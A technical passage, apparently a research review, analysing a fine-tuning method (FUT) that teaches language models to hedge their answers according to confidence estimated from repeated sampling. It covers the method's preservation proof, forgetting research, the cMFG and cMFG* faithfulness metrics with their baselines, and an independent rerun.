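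"Impossible" is harder to defend because the model has just produced the answer, so it must assign that answer some probability. A confidence of 0 means only that nine other samples all contradicted it. If the model gives an answer 15% of the time, and every different answer counts as a contradiction, there is a 23% chance (0.85 to the ninth power) that none of the nine will repeat it and FUT will label it "impossible".

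A phrase such as "My best guess is Roger Michell, but I'm very unsure" would express doubt but still give the name. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* gives many examples that express doubt without denying the answer. Its researchers asked models to state the same answer at several levels of confidence. For low confidence, one model produced a sentence about a pianist's invitation to the White House that begins "My best guess is that Ken Noda was 20". Examples at the lowest level that still gave an answer include "I'm not sure, but Ken Noda could have been 20 when he was invited."

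These phrases have two drawbacks for FUT. First, "best guess" would often be false, because FUT trains on all ten sampled responses, including answers the model rarely gives. In the Big Bird example, Oscar appears in only two of the ten responses and Elmo in five, so "My best guess is Oscar" would be false. "It could be Oscar, but I'd more likely name someone else" would be accurate but a little odd.

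The other drawback is that readers may underestimate how uncertain the answer is. Five people rated the sentence "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" between 45 and 65 out of 100 for confidence, which is far too high for an answer with a confidence of 0.1. Adding "but I'm very unsure" should lower the rating, though it may not create four distinct levels below 0.40. Avoiding denials might therefore mean using fewer levels, which seems reasonable given how imprecisely people read the existing ones.

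Eikema and colleagues ran into the denial problem in their own evaluation. They found that a model checking two answers for contradictions could mistake a hedge such as "almost impossible" for a contradiction even when both answers named the same person. They therefore told GPT-5 to remove the hedges before comparing answers, and warned it not to replace them with negations. One of their worked examples turns "It's impossible that he was a right winger" into "He was a right winger." (The training data didn't need this precaution, because DeBERTa compared the answers before FUT added any hedges.)

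Defining an answer's content without its hedge makes it possible to check whether a model still names the same people equally often after fine-tuning. Suppose a model names Oscar in two of ten replies before fine-tuning, and afterwards says "It is almost impossible that Oscar did it" in two of ten. If the second version counted as "not Oscar", FUT would appear to have changed the model's answers even if it had worked perfectly. But users read the hedge as part of the answer. A model could name each person exactly as often as before, while many of its replies went from proposing a name to, in the reader's eyes, ruling it out.

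## The training step and the argument that answers stay the same

By this stage FUT has turned each sampled answer into a hedged one, such as "It is possible that Elmo pushed Big Bird." FUT then fine-tunes the model on these sentences so that it learns to add the hedge itself in a single reply, without drawing nine other samples for comparison. Eikema and colleagues give a short proof that adding the hedges doesn't change the distribution of answers. The proof is correct, but it applies only to the training examples, and the replies users read can still differ a good deal from those.

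### How the training works

Eikema and colleagues start from three open models: OLMo 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They use the versions saved right after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to follow instructions by imitating examples. The finished versions are trained further, which may change how much their answers vary, so the results may not carry over to them exactly.

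In each training example, the input is the prompt that produced a sample, and the target is that sample with its hedge. Ten samples for each of the 5,654 PopQA questions give up to 56,540 examples.

The training method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the weights to make the target text as probable as possible. The loss for each target token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so a token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. A model that never hedges therefore has a high loss on the added hedging words, and much of the early training goes into learning them.

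Eikema and colleagues trained each model on the data three times over. They tried four learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. For each model they kept the rate with the lowest loss on held-out examples, which was 0.00001 for the larger OLMo model and 0.000005 for the other two. Tuning one model took about 2.5 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor, in addition to the 15 hours for generating the data.

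### The preservation argument

The proof uses an idea from probability theory called a *pushforward*. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and reports only "odd" or "even". Each report has probability one half, which is the total probability of the rolls that lead to it. This distribution over reports is the pushforward of the die's distribution by the reporting rule.

FUT's proof uses two such rules. The rule *f* adds the hedge to a sampled response. The rule *n* takes any response, hedged or not, and keeps only its content, which in the Big Bird example is the culprit's name.

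1. The original model gives each response *y* a probability p(*y*). Applying *n* to its responses gives the answer distribution: 0.5 for Elmo, 0.3 for Grover and 0.2 for Oscar.
2. Applying *f* to the same responses gives a distribution over hedged responses, the pushforward of p by *f*. FUT's training examples are samples from this distribution.
3. Adding a hedge never changes the name, so n(f(*y*)) = n(*y*) for every response.
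4. The hedged responses that name Elmo are therefore exactly the ones whose originals named Elmo, and their total probability is still 0.5. The same holds for Grover and Oscar.
5. Maximum likelihood moves the model towards the distribution that produced its training examples. If the model matches that distribution, it names each culprit as often as it did before.

In practice, *f* also depends on the other nine samples, so the same sentence may get "possible" in one batch and "likely" in another. This doesn't affect the proof, because *n* discards any hedge. The proof would hold even if FUT picked its hedges at random. Success at preserving the answers is therefore no evidence of success at hedging them faithfully, or vice versa.

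### When the fit or the rewriting is imperfect

Step 5 assumes a perfect fit, which no real training run achieves. The usual measure of the remaining gap is the *KL divergence*. For each response, take the ratio of its probability under the training distribution to its probability under the tuned model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over responses drawn from the training distribution. It is zero only if the two distributions match, and with unlimited data, maximum likelihood minimises it. It grows without limit as the model's probability for any response in the data approaches zero, so training discourages the model from dropping rare answers such as Oscar.

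A nearly perfect fit is almost as good as a perfect one. (This bound and the worked numbers in the rest of this section are calculations made for illustration. They are not results from Eikema and colleagues.) Ignoring the hedges and the wording can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the answers is no larger than the divergence between the full responses. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits the *total variation distance* (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 for identical to 1 for disjoint:

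TVD ≤ √(KL / 2)

A divergence of 0.02 would limit the TVD to 0.1. The TVD would be 0.1 if, for example, the probability of Elmo fell from 0.5 to 0.4 and the probability of Grover rose from 0.3 to 0.4.

The loss on held-out examples doesn't show how large the divergence is. Even a model that matched the training distribution perfectly would have a loss well above zero, because no model can predict which of several possible answers will be drawn at random. Choosing the learning rate with the lowest loss therefore finds the closest of the four fits but doesn't show how close it is.

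Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of a distribution. Ten draws from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 match those proportions exactly only 8.5% of the time, and an answer with a probability of 0.05 is missing from ten draws 60% of the time. A model that memorised the ten replies to each question would learn these sampling errors along with the hedges. But the errors differ from question to question, so a model that learned only what the questions have in common would mostly not learn them.

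The more important limit is that the training data cover 5,654 questions, and users will nearly always ask something else. A new question has no training samples to keep its answer the same. Whether the answer changes then depends on whether the model has learned a general habit of adding a hedge without changing the name it gives. A proof about the training data can't establish this, so it has to be measured. Eikema and colleagues found that the answers stayed close to the original ones on PopQA.

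Step 3 is exact for postfixing, but it holds for interweaving only if the rewriting model never changes the name. If that model changed the name in 5% of the sentences, the TVD between the original answers and those in the training data would be at most 0.05. It would be lower if the mistakes were scattered, because they would partly cancel out, but not if they consistently favored one name over another. For example, if the rewriting model replaced half of the Oscars with Elmo as the more plausible name, 50/30/20 would become 60/30/10, and a perfectly fitted model would learn the new proportions.

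### Balancing the confidence levels

The proof also assumes that the training examples contain each answer as often as the model gives it. The recipe may conflict with this assumption, since Eikema and colleagues write that they stratified the training data across ten confidence bins "to ensure balanced supervision". Each bin contains one of the ten possible confidence values, so in perfectly balanced data every value would account for a tenth of the examples, and "likely", which covers two values, for a fifth.

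Choosing examples by confidence is understandable, because confident answers are probably scarce in the raw samples, and a model that rarely encountered "very likely" in training might not learn when to use it. But an answer's confidence depends on how often the model gives it, so this selection can change how often each answer appears.

Suppose a model answers a question with one name in eight of ten samples and another name in two. The common name has a confidence of 7/9 and the rare one 1/9, so they fall in different bins. If the balancing keeps examples from the common name's bin at half the rate of examples from the rare name's bin, the common name's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the rare name's stays at 0.2, and the 80/20 split becomes 67/33. A 60/40 split treated the same way becomes 43/57, which changes the model's most common answer.

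The hedges would then be wrong as well, because FUT calculated them from the original proportions. A model that learned the 67/33 split would give the rare name a third of the time, which calls for "somewhat doubtful", but it would have learned to describe that name as "almost impossible".

The shift could also go the other way. If low-confidence examples are more plentiful, balancing would remove more of those instead. Keeping the rare name at half the rate of the common one turns 80/20 into 89/11, so the model would become more consistent than it was. Questions on which all ten samples agree, or all ten differ, are unaffected either way because their samples all fall in one bin. The distortion affects questions with a mixture of common and rare answers, where a reader most needs a graded hedge.

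Whether any of this happened depends on how Eikema and colleagues balanced the data, which they don't explain in the paper. Discarding individual responses from crowded bins or duplicating responses from sparse ones would cause the problem. Selecting whole questions and keeping all ten samples for each would not, because the proportions within every question would stay the same. "Stratified" could also mean only that the training and held-out sets had the same mix of confidence levels. That would be harmless, but "balanced supervision" suggests something stronger. Their released code should show which method they used. If every question in the final training set still has ten different samples, the balancing left the proportions unchanged.

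### Why the greedy answer can change anyway

Even if the tuned model matched the hedged distribution perfectly, a user might get a different answer than before tuning. The proof guarantees that the total probability of each answer stays the same, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time without computing those totals, so its result depends on the order of the words.

For example, the original model might give one name with probability 0.4 and six other names with probability 0.1 each when answering a question. If it always uses the same sentence pattern and the names begin with different tokens, greedy decoding returns the most likely name. With exact confidence values, FUT's table assigns "somewhat doubtful" to that name and "impossible" to each of the other six.

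If the hedge comes first, as in "It is impossible that X directed it", the model generates the hedge before any name. The six rare names share a hedge, so "impossible" has a probability of 0.6 and "somewhat doubtful" only 0.4. Greedy decoding therefore picks "impossible". The leading name never follows that hedge, so the user gets one of the six rare names, presented as impossible. If the hedge comes last, greedy decoding picks the leading name, which has a probability of 0.4 against 0.1 for each rare name, and then adds "It is somewhat doubtful". Both formats have the same answer distribution, so unbiased sampling would produce the leading name 40% of the time with either.

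Even with the noise in FUT's confidence estimates, the leading name is less likely than each rare name after the most likely opening. With nine comparisons, an answer whose true probability is 0.1 gets a confidence of 0 only 39% of the time, so the rare names are spread over several hedges. By the binomial probabilities, the most likely opening is "almost impossible", at 26%, just ahead of "impossible" at 24%. After "almost impossible", each rare name has a 15% chance of coming next, and the leading name has a 9% chance.

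The leading answer is at risk whenever the answers under some other hedge have a larger combined probability than the answers under its own hedge. This is most likely when a model gives its top answer a low probability and spreads the rest over many guesses, as it often will for the director of a little-known film. Eikema and colleagues' interweaving model does put its hedges first. All twelve of the replies they print from it begin with "It is" and a hedge.

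One of their examples fits this pattern. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original 13-billion-parameter model answers "Bruce Beresford" under greedy decoding. After interweaving, the greedy answer is that it is "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did, and none of the five further samples they print mentions Beresford. Putting the hedge first could have caused this change, but the fine-tuning may also have changed the answer distribution. Beresford may also never have been the most common answer, if the probability of a more common one was split among many wordings.

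The overall mix of hedges is weak evidence for the same conclusion. On the PopQA evaluation questions, the interweaving model used "impossible" in about 34% of its replies and "certain" in 2%, while the postfixing model used them in 27% and 8%. A format that favours the most crowded hedge would produce a gap like this, but other differences between the two models might too. Accuracy fell by at most a few percentage points under either method.

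### Why a model's own outputs disturb it less

Training a model on its own samples should leave its answers mostly unchanged, because the changes to the score behind each answer cancel on average. If the model gives Oscar a probability of 0.2, a training example that names Oscar raises his score in proportion to 0.8, the distance to certainty. An example that names someone else lowers it in proportion to 0.2. When exactly a fifth of the examples name Oscar, the average change is proportional to 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The same cancellation happens for every name and every token, provided the text comes from the model itself. If the examples came from another source that always blamed Grover, each one would lower Oscar's score.

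With postfixing, the original sentence is the model's own text, so at the start of training the only consistent pressure is to continue where the model used to stop and to produce the words that follow. The weights that produce hedges also help to produce names, so the answers may drift as the hedges improve. If they do, the pressures on the answers no longer cancel, and the training examples pull the answers back towards their original proportions. This correction depends on the examples keeping those proportions. If Oscar appeared in a third of them instead of a fifth, training would make the model name him more often, until it did so a third of the time.

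Interweaving has less of this protection because another model wrote part of each sentence, and the name now follows a hedge that the original model hardly ever used. The tuned model must therefore learn which names go with which hedge, and it reproduces the original proportions only if it gets both the hedges and the names right.

Research on *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of existing abilities during fine-tuning, partly supports this reasoning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, one task at a time, and measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the knowledge test on text from a larger Llama model, gained 11.1 percentage points on that test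 and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tasks. With reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new answers and earns a reward for correct ones, it gained 14.6 points with no average loss on the other tasks.

They also tested a method close to FUT's, in which a model trains on answers it generated once, before training began. For instruction following, this caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's text but clearly more than reinforcement learning did, so using self-generated data does not guarantee that a model won't forget.

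Two differences from that test should help FUT. Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers, which deliberately shifts the model's distribution, whereas FUT also trains on wrong ones. Their default learning rate was 0.0001, and when they cut it to 0.00001, the models forgot less but also learned less of the new task. The rates chosen for FUT are no higher than 0.00001. This suggests that FUT changes the model relatively gently, though the comparison is rough because the effect of a learning rate depends on the rest of the training set-up.

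Chen and colleagues found that generating fresh data at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting. FUT could do the same, but it would lose the correction that the original samples provide. If the model's answers drifted from their original distribution during the first pass, training on the original samples would pull them back. Fresh samples would come from the drifted model, so training on them would preserve the new answers instead. Generating fresh data protects a model's abilities on other tasks, which is a different goal from keeping its answers to the training questions in fixed proportions.

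In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain forgetting by how far the tuned model moves from the original on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-labelling experiment and 71% in their language-model experiments. In the image experiment, supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. What the model learned evidently mattered more than the training algorithm, which is encouraging for a method that changes only the hedges.

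But their measure is hard to apply to FUT because it covers the full text, not just the answers. Suppose the original model never hedges, and the tuned one gives the same answers but hedges 99% of the time. Every unhedged response becomes a hundred times less probable, so the divergence is about 4.6, even though no answer has changed. A high value could come from a change in tone or a change in answers. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

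*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that choosing training settings for the largest gain on a new task can cause severe forgetting, both in ordinary supervised fine-tuning and in a method that builds its training signal from the model's own generations. Eikema and colleagues chose their learning rates by the loss on hedged PopQA answers. That loss penalises a model whose answers to such questions drift, unless the held-out examples were themselves unbalanced, but it doesn't measure other abilities.

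In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had models act as their own teachers with the help of extra information, such as the solution to a maths problem. This worsened the performance of models that reason at length before answering. FUT's hedges also contain information that the model lacks when it replies, since they come from nine other samples. The parallel is only partial, because the names contain no such information. None of the models that Eikema and colleagues tuned was a reasoning model.

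The training data could also protect a model's behaviour outside short factual questions. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) treats forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data, and reports that mixing such data into fine-tuning greatly reduces it. When the earlier data were unavailable, text generated by the model itself worked just as well. FUT's examples already protect the model's behaviour on questions like those in PopQA. Adding the original model's replies to other kinds of prompts would protect its behaviour there too, but those replies would have no hedges, so they would also teach the model to stop hedging on prompts that don't look like trivia questions.

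## How faithfulness is scored and what the tests found

The tests of FUT use a faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each assertion in a response, take the gap between its decisiveness D and its confidence C. Then average the gaps and subtract the average from 1:

F = 1 − average of |D − C| over the response's assertions

The plain reply "Elmo pushed Big Bird" has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.44, so it scores 0.44. If readers take "possible" to mean 0.5, "It is possible that Elmo pushed Big Bird" scores 0.94. Gaps between decisiveness and confidence are averaged across assertions, so a response with two assertions, one with no gap and one with a gap of 0.4, scores 0.8. A gap of a given size lowers the score by the same amount whether the response sounds too sure or too doubtful.

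### Averaging over a whole test

If a model's score is its average F over all its answers, the score depends heavily on how consistent the model is. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its average F equals its average confidence. For example, it would score 0.8 if its average confidence were 0.8.

Yona and colleagues therefore proposed conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). It sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. It then averages F within each bin and averages the ten results, so each bin counts equally, however few answers it contains.

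Weighting the bins equally gives a few answers a lot of influence. In Eikema and colleagues' test on 932 PopQA questions, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with interweaved hedges used "quite likely" about 28 times and "certain" about 17 times. If the model's real confidence has a similar spread, some bins contain only a couple of dozen answers, yet each bin determines a tenth of the score, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models are probably noise.

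### What a model can score without tracking its confidence

A cMFG score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model would score if its hedges were unrelated to its confidence. This baseline is 0.5 for a model that never hedges, but it is higher for most other uninformative strategies. Published papers apply the 0.5 figure more broadly. Yona and colleagues give it both for a model that always answers decisively and for one that picks its decisiveness at random, and Eikema and colleagues repeat it. Liu and colleagues, who reran FUT in 2026, give it for any random or constant level of expressed confidence.

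I calculated the scores in the table from the metric's definition. They are not experimental results, and neither 0.67 nor 0.75 appears in the three papers' explanations of the metric. The calculation treats confidence as evenly spread from 0 to 1 because cMFG weights all confidence levels equally.

| Strategy | Average gap | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Never hedge (D = 1) | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Pick D at random, evenly between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
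| Always say "possible" (D = 0.5) | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Reverse the scale (D = 1 − C) | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Use two hedges correctly (D = 0.25 when C is below 0.5, otherwise 0.75) | 1/8 | 0.88 |
| Match confidence exactly (D = C) | 0 | 1.00 |

For a model that never hedges, the gap between decisiveness and confidence (C) is 1 − C, which averages one half. If decisiveness is random, the average gap is the average distance between two random points on a line of length 1, which is one third. If a model always says "possible", its decisiveness is never more than 0.5 away from its confidence, and the average gap is one quarter.

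More generally, a model that uses the same decisiveness *d* for every answer scores 0.5 + *d*(1 − *d*), which ranges from 0.5 when *d* is 0 or 1 to 0.75 when *d* is 0.5. A model that picks hedges at random, or by any other method that ignores confidence, scores an average of these values, so it also falls between 0.5 and 0.75. Random hedging scores exactly 0.5 only if every answer has a decisiveness of 0 or 1.

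The bottom of the scale is also misleading, because the lowest possible score is about 0.25, not 0. A model would get that score by being fully decisive whenever its confidence is below one half and flatly denying its answer whenever its confidence is above one half. Eikema and colleagues describe 0 as the score for decisiveness that runs opposite to confidence, but a model that perfectly reversed the scale, sounding surest about its least consistent answers, would score 0.50, the same as one that never hedged.

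A score clearly above 0.75 therefore means that hedges track confidence to some extent, but a lower score could come from weak tracking or from vague hedging with no tracking at all. The best results for prompted models in 2024 were in this ambiguous range. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.63, while most other combinations of model and prompt stayed below 0.6. Adding "possible" to a random half of the answers would give 0.625. For two of the best combinations, Yona and colleagues directly compared decisiveness with confidence and found only a weak correlation.

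For this reason, a cMFG score near 0.75 needs a second measure. One option is a rank correlation, which measures whether higher-confidence answers also sound more decisive. Another is a reliability plot, which shows the average decisiveness at each level of confidence. A model that always said "possible" would produce a flat line, and a faithful model would produce a rising diagonal. Eikema and colleagues publish neither measure for their full test set.

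### GPT-5 as the judge

Eikema and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate how decisive each answer sounded and to check it against 20 further samples for contradictions. This cost about $25 for each combination of model and question set.

To test the ratings, they labelled 100 of the interweaving model's answers by hand, using the values from Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with these labels, which is strong agreement about the order of the hedges. But the correlation would be the same if the ratings were all too high or too low, and cMFG depends on their actual values. The labels also came from a table of average meanings, so the test doesn't measure how ordinary readers would interpret the sentences.

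They then labelled 100 pairs of answers as contradictory or not, and GPT-5 agreed with 92% of the labels. Judging by the model's hedges, about 70% of such pairs contradict each other, so always answering "contradiction" would match roughly 70% of the labels. GPT-5 did much better, but its errors could still distort the confidence values. If it were wrong 8% of the time in each direction, an answer that agreed with every sample would appear to have a confidence of 0.92, and one that agreed with none would appear to have 0.08. A perfectly hedged model would therefore score a few hundredths too low.

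Measuring confidence from 20 samples adds some noise, so even a model whose hedges exactly matched its true probabilities would typically score below 1. By a rough calculation, it would score about 0.93, because the measured confidence would differ from the true value by 0.07 on average.

### Results on PopQA

The table shows cMFG on the 932 PopQA questions that Eikema and colleagues kept out of training. All answers come from greedy decoding.

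| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | FUT, interweaving | FUT, postfixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Under the plain prompt, the untuned models scored about the same as a model that never hedges would. That baseline is about 0.52 rather than 0.50 because, with 20 samples, the possible confidence values lie slightly above the middle of most bins. Asking the models to hedge raised their scores by 0.02 to 0.07.

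Interweaving gave every model its highest score, 0.19 to 0.26 above the plain prompt. Postfixing was less reliable, bringing both OLMo models above 0.7 but leaving Tülu 3 at 0.59, no better than asking the untuned model to hedge.

Only the two interweaving OLMo models score above 0.75. The other four tuned models would have scored higher if they had attached "It is possible" to every answer. Their hedges may still be informative, because a model that uses the whole range of hedges can make larger errors than one that always uses a middle hedge. A fairer baseline would randomly reassign each model's own hedges among its answers.

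Eikema and colleagues publish how many times the 13-billion-parameter model used each hedge, so this baseline can be estimated. If each hedge's decisiveness falls within its range in FUT's table, shuffling the hedges would give a score of about 0.63 to 0.65 with either format. The model actually scored 0.78 with interweaving and 0.73 with postfixing, so its hedges do track its confidence, and interweaved hedges track it better. Tülu 3's hedge counts aren't published, so its postfixing score could reflect weak tracking or none.

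### Other questions, numbers and decoding methods

FUT's training questions came only from PopQA, where questions follow a few fixed patterns. Eikema and colleagues tested whether the hedging carried over to other datasets by giving the 13-billion-parameter model 932 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. With interweaving, the model scored 0.76 for faithfulness on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. With postfixing, it scored 0.74 on both. The untuned model scored 0.53 on both with the plain prompt and about 0.6 when asked to hedge.

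The model had clearly learned more than which PopQA patterns call for doubt. But both new sets also consist of short factual questions, and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that neither is strictly outside the training domain.

They also trained a version that expresses confidence as a number instead of hedging, using the same sampled answers and confidence estimates. A small network on top of OLMo 2 13B predicts the confidence from the model's internal representation of a question and answer, and training adjusts the whole model to reduce the squared error. This version scored 0.81 on PopQA and 0.78 on each of the other two sets, slightly above interweaving.

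The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that numbers track confidence better than words. On PopQA, only 1% of the numerical predictions were below 0.1 and none were above 0.8, whereas the interweaving model used "impossible" for 34% of its answers. Training on squared error encourages predictions near the middle because they are never very far off. Such predictions also score well under cMFG, for the same reason that always saying "possible" does. Shuffling the numerical predictions would still give about 0.70, which is 0.11 below the actual score. For interweaving, the difference is 0.13 to 0.15.

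A number does have practical advantages, though, because it needs no judge to rate its decisiveness and software could turn it into whichever phrase each user would understand best.

The decoding method made little difference. With interweaving, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 on PopQA under greedy decoding, 0.76 under unbiased sampling and 0.80 under *nucleus sampling*. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, here 0.7. The unbiased sampling result matters most because FUT is meant to hedge every answer the model might give, including the unlikely ones.

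### Where the hedges go wrong

Eikema and colleagues examined two overlapping groups of failures on PopQA: answers with a faithfulness score below 0.5, and answers that scored lower after tuning than before.

| Version of OLMo 2 13B | Score below 0.5 | Score lower than before tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Interweaving | 50 (5%) | 94 (10%) |
| Postfixing | 196 (21%) | 78 (8%) |
| Numerical | 8 (1%) | 120 (13%) |

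For the interweaving and numerical versions, the largest drops occurred on questions where the model was highly confident but the tuned version expressed too much doubt. This is partly because the untuned model almost never hedges, so it already scores well on answers it gives consistently. If tuning leaves an answer and its confidence unchanged, the score can fall only when the confidence is above 0.5 and the new hedge expresses too much doubt. For example, calling an answer with a confidence of 0.95 "likely" lowers its score from 0.95 to about 0.7.

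Such cases harm users, who may now doubt answers that the model gives almost every time. Of the interweaving model's 50 answers that score below 0.5, 26 have one of the four most doubtful hedges, and answers with these hedges can score that low only by understating the model's confidence. Another 20 make the opposite error, using "likely" or a stronger hedge and overstating the model's confidence. These stronger hedges appear in 40% of the low-scoring answers but only 19% of all answers.

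Postfixing has a different problem. Answers hedged with "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible" make up 72% of those scoring below 0.5, compared with 48% of all its answers. In some of these cases, the model may have learned to attach a hedge expressing very low confidence to an answer it gives consistently. In others, GPT-5 may have misjudged how decisive the answer sounds.

Postfixed answers state a claim flatly and hedge it afterward, but every hedged example in GPT-5's instructions puts the hedge before the claim. The manual check of GPT-5's ratings also used only interweaved answers. If GPT-5 treated some of the flat statements as fairly decisive, postfixing would score too low. Human readers could make the same mistake, so better instructions for the judge would not remove this weakness of the format.

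The type of question made only a modest difference. Questions that ask for a person make up 84% of the test set and 94% of the interweaving model's scores below 0.5, but there are only 50 such scores. The numerical version did relatively worse on questions about occupations, which make up 8% of the test set and 15% of the questions on which its score fell.

### A revised score

The June 2026 rerun by Liu and colleagues uses a modified metric called cMFG*. They objected that when a model never has low confidence, some of cMFG's ten bins are empty, and the researcher has to leave them out or fill in a value. They also objected that filling in 0.5 would be unfair to a model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1 and whose hedges match it perfectly. With four perfect bins and six set to 0.5, that model would score only 0.70.

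cMFG* averages over just the confidence range that a model actually uses. It first sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. It then averages F within each group and weights each average by the width of the confidence range that the group covers:

cMFG* = Σ (width of group × average F in group) / Σ (width of group)

No group is empty, and the perfectly hedged model in the example scores 1.

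This solves the problem of empty bins, but uninformative hedges can still score well. If a model's confidence covers the full range from 0 to 1, always saying "possible" scores 0.75. Uninformative strategies can score higher if the range is narrower. When confidence lies between 0.6 and 1, a model that never hedges gets 0.80, and one that gives every answer a decisiveness of 0.8 gets 0.90. These figures are again calculated from the definition. The baseline for uninformative strategies now depends on the model and the questions, so two models with the same cMFG* may differ greatly in how well their hedges track their confidence.

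The weighting can also treat the confidence range unevenly. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers have a confidence of 1, 90 lie between 0.8 and 1, and 10 are scattered below 0.8. If the answers are split into ten groups of 100, the lowest group contains every answer with a confidence below 1. It covers almost the entire range, so it determines nearly the whole score. Within that group, the 90 fairly confident answers outweigh the other 10, even though they cover only a fifth of the range.

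Gani and colleagues used cMFG* to evaluate reasoning models, and their results illustrate the need for a second measure. With confidence based on repeated sampling, the two main models averaged seemingly respectable scores of 0.66 and 0.67, but the average rank correlation between decisiveness and this kind of confidence was only 0.10 for whole reasoning traces and 0.16 for individual steps.

One of their highest scores, 0.91, came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, using a confidence estimate based on the model's internal activations. Its average decisiveness was 0.97 and its average confidence was 0.94. A model that never hedged would get the same score if its confidence ranged from about 0.83 to 1.

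### The independent rerun

Liu and colleagues applied FUT to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and to Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off. They used Eikema and colleagues' published code, repeated the original paper's main experiments to check it, and searched for the best training settings for each model. They again trained only on PopQA, then tested the models on 1,000 examples from each of ten tasks. The tasks included short factual questions (PopQA and SimpleQA), science exams, competition mathematics, questions with no answer, and detecting false statements in other texts.

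Liu and colleagues' evaluation differs from the original in some details. They sampled the answers instead of using greedy decoding and scored them sentence by sentence. Qwen3-32B checked whether each sentence was consistent with 20 other responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated decisiveness. They also list a system prompt for the FUT models that asks for precise hedging and describes the model as having "high metacognitive sensitivity". FUT's training data used only a plain request for a brief answer, so the test prompt differed from the one the models were trained on.

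Across the ten tasks, FUT raised the average cMFG* from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen. The table also gives the averages for the older metric and for three prompted commercial models.

| Model | cMFG* | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with FUT | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B with FUT | 0.67 | 0.58 |
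| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.61 | 0.51 |

FUT improves both models on both metrics, but Llama gains more on cMFG (0.17, versus 0.05 for Qwen) and Qwen gains more on cMFG* (0.13, versus 0.06 for Llama). These scores don't show which model learned to hedge better, and a correlation for each model would be more useful than another average.

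Llama's cMFG* rose on eight of the ten tasks and fell slightly on the other two, the exam questions in MMLU and the language-understanding problems in SuperGLUE. Qwen's rose on nine, but almost half of its total gain came from one set of science questions, ARC-Challenge, where its score went from 0.07 to 0.71.

A starting score of 0.07 means that decisiveness and confidence differed by about 0.93 on average. A gap that large seems more likely to come from a problem with the answer format or the judging than from ordinary overconfidence. Without ARC-Challenge, Qwen's average rises from 0.59 to 0.67, a gain similar to Llama's.

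Liu and colleagues conclude that FUT works mainly on questions similar to its training task, but their results for Qwen suggest otherwise. After tuning, Qwen scored only 0.57 on PopQA, the training task, up from 0.53, and its score on SimpleQA fell from 0.57 to 0.48. It scored much higher on several tasks very unlike PopQA, including 0.74 on detecting false statements. Llama's scores after tuning were all between 0.63 and 0.70, with mathematics at the lower end and PopQA near the top, which gives the claim some support.

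None of FUT's twenty scores in the rerun is above 0.75, so cMFG* alone can't show that FUT's hedges did better than a fixed, middling one. Liu and colleagues also made reliability plots for PopQA, which give more direct evidence, and they report that both the original and the FUT-tuned models did badly when confidence was low. This is a serious weakness because low-confidence answers most need a hedge.

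Eikema and colleagues' error analysis is more favourable to low confidence, at least for interweaving. "Impossible" and "almost impossible" were less common among that model's failures than among its answers overall. The two evaluations used different base models, prompts, judges and sampling methods, any of which could explain the disagreement. Testing the original OLMo models with and without Liu and colleagues' prompt would help to separate the possible causes.

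The rerun is independent of FUT's developers but not neutral, because Liu and colleagues were testing FUT as a baseline for their own method, which averages 0.82 to 0.84 on cMFG*. Before its main training on PopQA, their method was trained on 1,800 examples drawn from all ten tasks, each labelled with confidence values, whereas FUT was trained only on PopQA. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method transfers better to unfamiliar tasks. This objection applies less to FUT's gains over the original models, although it is unclear which prompt those models received in the rerun.

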